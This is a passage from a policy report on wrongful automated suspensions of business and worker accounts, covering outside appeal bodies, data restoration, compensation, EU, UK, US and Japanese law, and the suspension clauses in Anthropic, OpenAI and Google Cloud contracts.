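A customer who loses an internal appeal may reasonably doubt that the company can judge its own decisions fairly. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt at outside review, but it only recently took its first case about an account ban. The case concerned the Instagram account that Meta had restricted ten times. The account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. In June 2026 the Board upheld Meta's decision to disable the account permanently.

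The Board was much more critical of how Meta handles bans in general. It found that one Meta page listed a 30-day restriction after five violations, while another listed it after ten. Meta also had no clear framework for deciding when a single violation was serious enough to end an account. Even the journalist got help only because she knew people at Meta, much as Hoffman's contacts at Anthropic seem to have helped Wicked Design.

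More than 750 people and organisations sent comments that met the Board's terms. Many commenters said they had lost accounts without understanding why, and some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board could not help them, because its charter does not let it hear users' appeals against account bans. It was reviewing this case because Meta had referred it.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles rather than formal recommendations. The principles include giving detailed reasons, disclosing the role of automation, allowing written appeals and publishing figures on disabled accounts. In *Poynter*, Board member Michael McConnell later described appeal mechanisms as often "opaque, impractical or unavailable". Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) also reported in July that Meta would respond in two months.

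The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on December 2, concerns a later case about an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture. A human reviewer had judged the picture, and the account had no other posts. The case should clarify whether one part of a profile can justify a permanent ban. But Meta referred this case too, and the user had not appealed. Neither case tests what happens to a business that has done nothing wrong.

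The Digital Services Act also lets people in the European Union take a dispute with an online platform to a certified body outside court. The platform pays most of the cost but does not have to follow the decision. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Its money therefore came indirectly from Meta, but it has still criticised the company.

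The Appeals Centre Europe's caseload is growing quickly. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. Where the Centre could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time, up from 59% in its previous report. The rate is much lower for platforms' own appeals. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally.

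But 74% is not an error rate for suspensions, partly because many of the disputes concern posts that a platform refused to remove. The previous report, which covers the year to March 2026, gives a clearer picture of account suspensions. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, cites figures from that report. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible complaints about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the necessary content in fewer than 100. In the few account cases that the Centre could review, it sided with the user only about a third of the time.

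That third may be too low an estimate for the remaining cases, because platforms may find it easier to supply evidence when they expect to win. Too few cases have been reviewed for anyone outside Meta to know whether it is.

When a platform supplies nothing to the Centre, the user wins by default. This happened in about 72% of the Centre's more than 10,000 decisions that year. Including the platform decisions that the Centre overturned after a review, users won nearly nine times out of ten. Most of these wins were defaults, so they don't show whether the platform's original decision was right. A user who won might also still be locked out, and platforms don't give the Centre consistent data on whether they carry out its decisions.

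The Centre's latest report notes some improvement in what Meta supplies for account suspensions. Google did far worse overall, supplying two of the more than 850 pieces of content the Centre requested in the year to September.

The Centre handles disputes about social media and Google Maps, so it can't help a business that loses its AI or cloud account. A provider of those services could create a second stage by agreeing to an independent adjudicator in its contracts. The European experience suggests two rules. The adjudicator's decisions should bind the provider, and the provider should have to restore the account if it doesn't supply its evidence within five days. A provider that has caught a criminal can avoid having to restore the account by default if it sends its evidence on time, in confidence if necessary.

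The provider should pay the adjudicator, but a body that also represents customers should appoint them. Otherwise the adjudicator might worry about losing the work after ruling against the provider too often. The adjudicator could also follow the example of Appeals Centre Europe, which lets users give the platform a chance to reverse its decision before the review begins.

### Restoring more than the login

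A business that wins its appeal may get back only the ability to log in. Wicked Design got its account back without most of its data, and Railway needed eight hours to recover from a suspension that lasted about twenty minutes. To prevent this, the provider has to preserve several things from the moment it suspends an account.

| What the provider should preserve | How to handle it during the suspension |
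|---|---|
| Files, chat histories and backups | Stop every deletion timer, and allow downloads unless the material itself is dangerous |
| Users, permissions and settings | Save a copy from just before the suspension |
| API keys and connections to other software | Disable them without deleting them; replace them if a hacker may have copied them |
| Scheduled tasks and incoming messages | Hold them in a queue, or record which ones failed |
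| Public name, followers, reviews and search ranking | Reserve the name and keep the rest hidden |
| Logs and the evidence for the decision | Keep them until the time for appeals and claims has passed |

Some customers will want the provider to delete their data instead. Anthropic lets every banned user delete their own account, which protects people who no longer trust the company with their files. Before customers delete anything, the provider should warn them that deletion may destroy the evidence for their appeal.

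A provider that has never practised restoring an account may discover too late that it can't. The nonprofit CTRL+Z has recorded 154 complaints since 2025 from journalists and news outlets about suspended or blocked accounts. Its litigation director, Luã Cruz, says in LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* that Meta sometimes never restores accounts, even after court orders, and cites technical difficulties. Cruz, who opposes Meta in these disputes, regards the delays as a legal strategy. Either explanation would be a reason to test restoration in advance. Engineers could suspend a realistic test account for a week, restore it and check every row of the table.

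The provider should also remove the violation from the customer's history, restore any linked accounts it suspended for the same reason, and notify anyone to whom it reported the customer of the correction. Meta restored the account of Roberto Suárez, an Instagram influencer with more than 500,000 followers, with its photos, followers and messages, but then suspended it again over alleged copyright violations. It restored the account a second time shortly after the Times asked about it. For a few months after a wrongful suspension, the provider could require a person to approve any new suspension of the same customer.

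The provider can't reverse other losses, such as lost sponsors. While JuneteenthNY was locked out, sponsors who looked it up found a page with only 500 followers, and some suspected a scam. A short public statement that the suspension was a mistake might have helped, if Rodney had wanted one. The provider can still pay for some of the damage.

### What compensation should cover

The usual remedy is a refund, which is a small fraction of the loss. Suppose the bookkeeping firm pays $30 a month for each of its 12 users. Nine days without access would entitle it to a refund of $108. If each employee lost two hours of work, worth $40 an hour, on each of the seven working days, the firm would lose $6,720, more than 60 times the refund.

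Paying the full loss would be fairer, but customers would struggle to prove how much they lost. Cheryl Gilson, who owns a printing business in Massachusetts, told Boston 25 News that losing her Facebook accounts had cost her several thousand dollars compared with the year before. Sales can fall for other reasons, and arguing about the cause could cost more than the claim is worth.

A fixed payment avoids most of that argument. At $50 per user for each working day, the bookkeeping firm would receive $4,200 without having to prove its losses. A business with larger losses could claim more, up to a limit, if it had records to support the claim.

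Hacked accounts are a harder case. Suspending Rodney's accounts was not wrongful in the sense used here, because someone had used them to break the rules. But once she had reported the hacking and proved her identity, the company was responsible for each further day she went without access, and compensation could start from then.

Compensation has one serious drawback, because a provider that pays for every mistake it admits has a reason to stop admitting them. It might restore accounts "as a courtesy" or reject more appeals. The provider should therefore owe the fixed payment whenever it restores an account without showing that the business broke a rule, whatever it calls the decision. If the two sides disagree about whether the business broke a rule, the outside adjudicator should decide.

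## What law and contract let a suspended business demand

A provider could voluntarily adopt every measure proposed so far, but whether a suspended business can insist on any of them depends mostly on the kind of business and the service it has lost. In Europe, a self-employed driver has rights against an automated suspension that a company with sixty employees lacks, and a shop on a marketplace can demand more than a firm that rents servers. This section describes the rules as of early December 2026, when the EU was considering changes to two of the main laws.

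### Individuals, including the self-employed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people, not companies. Its Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Losing an account that provides most of someone's income would normally be significant enough. A freelance designer or other sole trader can rely on Article 22 because the law treats the owner and the business as the same person, but a limited company can't, even if its owner is its only employee.

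There are three exceptions. A provider may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Providers will usually choose the contract exception and argue that nobody could serve millions of customers without automation. European regulators interpret "necessary" strictly, so a provider would struggle to show that automation was necessary if a person could have checked the decision first.

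A provider might also try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the customer might not get an explanation from either company, since the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing.

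The ruling most clearly helps someone whose provider closed their account because of another company's fraud score. If the provider calculates the score itself and employs the reviewer, the dispute will be about whether the reviewer really took part in the decision. The provider would have a weak defence if the reviewer saw a score and five excerpts and confirmed the suspension in under two minutes.

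Britain has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person and offer a way to comment, contest the decision and get human intervention. The stricter rule still applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British freelancer can therefore usually demand a human review after losing an account, but cannot insist on one beforehand. The British rules apply whenever no human was meaningfully involved, so a token click of approval does not exempt a decision from them.

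The EU may also relax Article 22, which the European Commission proposed rewriting in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to PPC Land, the new text would let a company automate a decision even if a person could have made it, which would remove the strongest objection to the contract exception. The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem less keen. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a Council draft had dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. In June, a draft report in the European Parliament also largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

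The governments settled their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations will begin only once Parliament has agreed on its own position, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a new law.

### The €825 million fine on Uber

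In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty for automated suspensions. The case covered European drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software checked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours or drivers accepting trips they did not intend to complete, and monitored customer ratings.

CNIL, France's data protection regulator, cooperated with the Dutch authority on the Uber case and summarised the findings in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found that Uber had deactivated drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions. The authority considers that Uber has since stopped the practice.

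Uber rejects the decision. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company replied that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also pointed out that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that number excludes fraud suspensions and other years, and the Dutch authority has not published a total.

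Uber has appealed, so the fine may shrink or disappear. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled in court or were still being contested. But in a separate case in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already rejected part of Uber's defence. It found that Uber had used automated decisions to deactivate some drivers accused of fraud, and that the staff involved had played little more than a symbolic role.

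For other providers, the treatment of temporary deactivations may matter most. A provider cannot assume that a reversible decision is minor, since a driver locked out for a week loses a week's fares.

The case also shows how slowly this kind of enforcement works. A French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, and the fine came six years later. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%. None of the money goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

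### People who work through an app

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gives people who work through apps, whether freelancers or employees, more protection than Article 22 does. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being", with no exception for consent or for the needs of a contract.

Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override a decision. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. Most providers can choose whether to give staff the authority to override decisions, but the directive requires platforms to do so.

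A suspended worker must get written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and access to a contact person with the authority to discuss the facts. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it cannot. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, including changing the system or switching it off if necessary. The bookkeeping firm would have benefited from nearly all of this, although two weeks is a long time to wait without an income.

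The directive leaves little room for the short automatic holds recommended earlier for suspected abuse. If a thief takes over a courier's account at night, the platform apparently needs a person on duty to block the account. A court might decide that stopping a single suspicious transaction does not restrict the account, but relying on that would be risky. A platform is safest if it keeps a reviewer available at all hours.

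Member states had until December 2, 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to an EUobserver survey cited in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that France's labour minister had acknowledged the country would miss the deadline. Germany's upper house of parliament asked the government for a bill in September, but the government had not published a draft by then, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

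These delays matter because a directive binds governments, so workers generally cannot enforce it against a private company until their own country has passed a law. A courier in Milan can now rely on Italian law for the new rights, while one in Lyon still depends on the GDPR. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistleblowers.

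Some delay may be harmless because several countries have recently held elections or soon will. But Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, who sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the new law to weaken protections for other workers.

### Businesses that sell through a platform

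The directive's rules on reasons and review do not apply to anyone who also counts as a "business user" under the European Union's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019. That regulation has its own rules on suspensions, and it protects companies as well as individuals.

A business user offers goods or services to consumers through a service that helps the two sides deal with each other directly. The term covers sellers on Amazon, developers in an app store and hotels on a booking site. It does not cover a firm that sells only to other businesses. The regulation also excludes payment services and online advertising tools, so an advertiser whom Google suspends cannot rely on it.

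If a platform restricts or suspends some of a seller's products, it must give reasons by the time the measure takes effect. If it terminates the whole service, it must give them at least 30 days beforehand. The reasons must refer to specific facts, including the content of any third-party complaint. If the platform reverses its decision, it must reinstate the seller without undue delay and restore access to the data produced by the seller's use of the service. A similar rule for AI companies would have helped Wicked Design.

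These rules leave several gaps. The rule on suspensions mentions only individual goods and services, so it may not cover a platform that suspends a seller's whole account without terminating it. The seller could argue that suspending every product still falls under that rule, or that a suspension with no end date is really a termination. The platform can also skip the 30 days' notice if a law requires it to act sooner, if national law gives it an urgent reason to end the contract, or if the seller has repeatedly broken its terms. In the last case it need not give reasons. A detector that wrongly flags the same product five times could make an innocent seller look like a repeat offender, although the platform must be able to prove the violations.

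Sellers can complain free of charge, and the platform must answer each complaint individually and within a reasonable time. It must also name at least two mediators and pay a reasonable share of their costs. But it may keep the suspension in force while it considers the complaint, and the regulation does not require a person to review it. Platforms that are small enterprises need not set up a complaint system or name mediators. A seller who cannot afford to sue may get help from a trade association, because the regulation lets qualifying associations go to court to stop breaches.

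The EU may remove all of these protections. The Digital Omnibus would repeal provisions of the regulation, according to a Council of the EU document. The governments' October position keeps a partial repeal, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Commission's original text would have kept the articles on suspensions and complaints until the end of 2032 because other EU laws, including the Platform Work Directive, refer to them. If the EU removed the articles without amending the directive, a self-employed worker who counted as a business user could lose the right to reasons under both laws.

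### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act protects both people and companies, whether or not they sell anything. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a hosting service to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it suspends or terminates a customer's account over illegal content or content that breaks its terms. The service must include the facts it relied on and disclose whether it used automated means.

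Hosting services include cloud providers as well as social media, but Article 17 applies only if the provider objects to information that the customer supplied. A cloud provider that suspends a customer for storing stolen files would owe the customer a statement. If the provider suspects the customer of mining cryptocurrency, it could argue that it objects to how the customer used its computers, not to any information.

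Under Article 20, online platforms, which make their users' content available to the public, must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. The platform may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Meta may therefore let software suspend a shop in Lisbon, but a person must be involved in deciding the shop's appeal.

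The wording does not settle how closely staff must supervise. A platform might let an AI decide every appeal and have a team check one in a hundred. It could argue that the team supervises the whole process, but customers whose appeals went unchecked could fairly reply that software alone decided them. Anyone designing an appeals system for the EU should assume that a person has to look at each rejection, at least until a court rules otherwise.

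A company that loses money because a provider broke the Act can claim compensation, but it has to show that the breach caused the loss. A shop might prove that Meta gave no proper reasons for suspending it and still struggle to prove that better reasons would have got its account back sooner. The shop could also go to Appeals Centre Europe, but Meta would not have to follow the decision.

Article 20 exempts small platforms and does not cover ordinary cloud hosting, which stores customers' data but does not itself make it public. It is less clear how far the Act applies to AI services. Anthropic treats only parts of Claude.ai as covered, and a company that sends text to a model through an API may not be using a hosting service.

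### Why the AI Act rarely applies

The EU's AI Act does not require human oversight of the software that suspends most businesses, because it does not classify that software as high-risk. DLA Piper, a law firm, describes human oversight as one of the central requirements for high-risk AI.

The Act applies the high-risk rules to AI in products such as cars, toys and medical devices, and to a list of uses. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* gives hiring people, detecting exam fraud and predicting crimes as examples of these uses. Enforcing the terms of an AI, cloud or marketplace account is not on the list, however much a customer depends on the account. Credit scoring for individuals is on it, but that entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

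App workers are the main exception, since the list includes AI that monitors workers or helps decide whether to end their contracts. But in June 2026 the EU adopted changes to the Act (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*) that postpone the high-risk rules for employment until December 2, 2027 (Mediafax, *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*).

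The Commission can propose additions to parts of this list, but adding account suspension might not help much. A provider could replace its model with a simple fixed rule and argue that it was no longer using AI as the Act defines it, and the bookkeeping firm would still be locked out. A rule covering suspensions of dependent businesses, whatever technology carries them out, would be harder to avoid.

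### The United States and Japan

The United States has no general law like these, so a suspended business there depends mainly on its contract. Online platforms also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which often defeats lawsuits over closed accounts because courts tend to treat the closure as a decision about what to publish. That reasoning applies better to closing a social media page than to shutting off a payroll company's servers, but the cloud provider can usually rely on its contract terms instead.

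Some workers have stronger local rights. Since 2025, Seattle has required many app companies to give workers 14 days' notice of most deactivations, the reasons for the decision, and a way to challenge it. As in Europe, the law protects the individual courier, not the company whose account has been closed.

Japan's Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms, in force since 2021, applies to the largest marketplaces, app stores and advertising services, as designated by the government. These include services run by Amazon, Apple and Google. They must tell a business why they are refusing to deal with it, normally 30 days ahead if they are ending the relationship completely. They must also have procedures for handling complaints.

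Each designated company reports every year to Japan's economy ministry, which publishes an assessment. The ministry is what Bovens calls a forum, here a body to which the companies must explain how they treat businesses in general. It relies mostly on publicity and recommendations, so the consequences can be mild. It does not decide individual sellers' claims. The law does not cover cloud hosting or AI models.

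### What the standard contracts allow

So the contract usually matters more than any statute for customers of AI and cloud companies. The table summarises the standard business terms that OpenAI issued in late 2023 and those that Anthropic and Google Cloud used in 2025. All three companies revise their terms, so a customer should check the version it accepted.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
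|---|---|---|---|
| When may it suspend? | If it reasonably believes that the customer or a user has broken its rules, or that the service is at risk; also for some legal, cost and supplier reasons | To obey the law, to prevent a credible risk of harm, or for repeated or material violations | If the customer does not fix a violation of the acceptable use policy; immediately if it suspects an intrusion or a risk to its network, for legal reasons, or if the customer breaks certain restrictions |
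| Must it warn first? | No; it will make reasonable efforts to send written notice | It will make reasonable efforts to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first | Yes, by 24 hours for an ordinary violation; not for an immediate suspension |
| Must it explain? | Not in any detail | Not in any detail | It will give the basis for an immediate suspension if the customer asks and the law allows it |
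| What will it pay? | Nothing for the consequences of a suspension | At most 12 months' fees, and no lost profits | At most 12 months' fees, and no lost revenue or profits |

Google Cloud's terms are the most favourable to customers on paper, because they give 24 hours to correct an ordinary violation. But the exceptions are broad, and Google can suspend a customer immediately for breaking certain restrictions, including a ban on mining cryptocurrency without permission. If Railway was suspended for suspected mining, as TechRadar reported, Google may not have owed it the 24 hours.

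All three contracts also have rules on termination, typically 30 days' notice or 30 days to fix a breach. These rules protect the customer less than they seem to, because the provider can suspend the service first. In January 2021, Amazon cut off web hosting for Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, over violent posts. Parler argued that Amazon owed it 30 days to fix any breach. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, noting that the contract also let Amazon act immediately. An innocent company would face the same kind of clause, although Parler's case was not a simple false positive.

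A wrongly suspended customer of Anthropic might argue that the company's belief was unreasonable. Suppose a detector has a precision of 15% for businesses, as in the earlier invented example, and the provider suspends everyone it flags. A belief that is wrong 85% of the time and that nobody has checked is hard to call reasonable. If that argument succeeded, the suspension would fall outside the clause, and perhaps outside the special exclusion of liability that goes with it. The provider would reply that it had acted on a real signal and that a reasonable belief can be mistaken. To win, the customer would probably need the provider's own test results, which it could get only through legal proceedings or an audit.

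Even then, the general limits on liability would still apply. The bookkeeping firm pays $360 a month, so a cap of 12 months' fees would be $4,320, well below the $6,720 of working time it lost. The firm might not recover even $4,320, because the provider could classify the loss as a kind the contract excludes.

National law sometimes overrides these limits. German courts examine standard terms between businesses strictly and rarely let a company exclude liability for gross negligence. In Britain, a limit in a company's standard terms often has to be reasonable, although some international contracts are exempt. California does not let a company use a contract to avoid liability for its own fraud or deliberate injury. An unintended classifier error is neither, so a customer whose contract falls under California law would need a different argument.

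### Clauses a customer could negotiate

Large customers can often change the standard terms. Most of the changes worth asking for would turn a good practice into a duty that a court can enforce.

| Clause | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | A person must confirm a violation before the provider suspends the whole organisation; short holds remain possible |
| Scope | The provider will block only the user, project or API key involved, unless this would not stop the harm |
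| Notice | 24 hours' warning to two named contacts, except when serious harm is under way |
| Reasons | The notice will state the rule, the user and the time of the suspected violation |
| Review | A named office with override authority will decide within 24 hours; otherwise access returns, apart from the suspected function |
| Data | The customer can export its data throughout, and the provider will delete nothing until 90 days after the appeal |
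| Liability | A fixed daily payment, outside the general cap, if the provider cannot show a violation |
| Disputes | An independent adjudicator whose decisions bind the provider and who can order access within days |

Providers will resist the liability clause most. A large cloud company might worry that one faulty rule could suspend thousands of customers and leave it owing money to all of them. A fixed daily payment with its own cap would make that risk easier to estimate.

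The deadline for review may be worth more to the customer than the fixed payment suggested earlier. The bookkeeping firm lost $960 on each working day without access. A decision within 24 hours would have saved it about $5,760, while the payment would have brought it $4,200. The deadline should also cost the provider less, if the provider employs enough reviewers.

A twelve-person firm that accepts a provider's terms by ticking a box has little chance of getting any of this alone. A trade association could negotiate standard terms for its members, or a software reseller could do so for its customers. A small firm can at least register a second administrator, keep a copy of its data elsewhere and find out in advance how to appeal. It could also arrange access to a similar model from another company.

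### Four claimants

Suppose four claimants in the EU have each lost an account to an automated decision, though none did anything wrong. The first is a self-employed Uber driver in France. The second is a couple in Portugal who sell lessons through Instagram, as the Hansons did. The third is a company whose sixty employees use Claude at work, and the fourth is a business that runs its software on Google Cloud.

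The driver would probably not count as a business user, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber provides transport and doesn't just connect drivers with passengers. The driver should therefore have all the rights in the Platform Work Directive once France has implemented it. The couple can combine several laws, and they keep their GDPR rights if they trade as individuals. If they set up a company, they lose the protection of the GDPR's Article 22 but keep that of the other two laws in the table.

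The two companies can demand much less. The one on Google Cloud has a contractual right to some warning in ordinary cases, and the EU's Data Act, though mainly meant for planned moves, helps it transfer its data to another provider. The company using Claude has the weakest position of the four. The GDPR does not protect companies, the Platform-to-Business Regulation does not apply because the company does not sell through Claude, and no other law clearly requires Anthropic to give it reasons. Outside the EU, both companies could usually rely only on their contracts.

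| Claimant | Can it demand reasons? | Can it demand a person's decision? | Can it get compensation? | What is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French driver on Uber | Yes, under the GDPR | Yes, under Article 22, unless an exception applies; then on request | Yes, under the GDPR, if the driver proves a breach and a loss | The directive's stricter rules, until France adopts them |
| Instagram business in Portugal | Yes, under the Digital Services Act, and under the Platform-to-Business Regulation if it sells to consumers there | On appeal, where staff must supervise; before the suspension only if Article 22 applies | Possibly, if a breach of the law caused the loss | A quick deadline, and an outside decision that binds Meta |
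| Company using Claude | Not clearly under any law; the standard contract promises only an effort to give notice | No | Unlikely under the standard contract | Nearly everything, unless it negotiates |
| Company hosted on Google Cloud | Yes, if Google objects to content; otherwise on request under the contract | No | Limited to 12 months' fees, without lost revenue | Human review, a deadline for appeals and payment for lost business |
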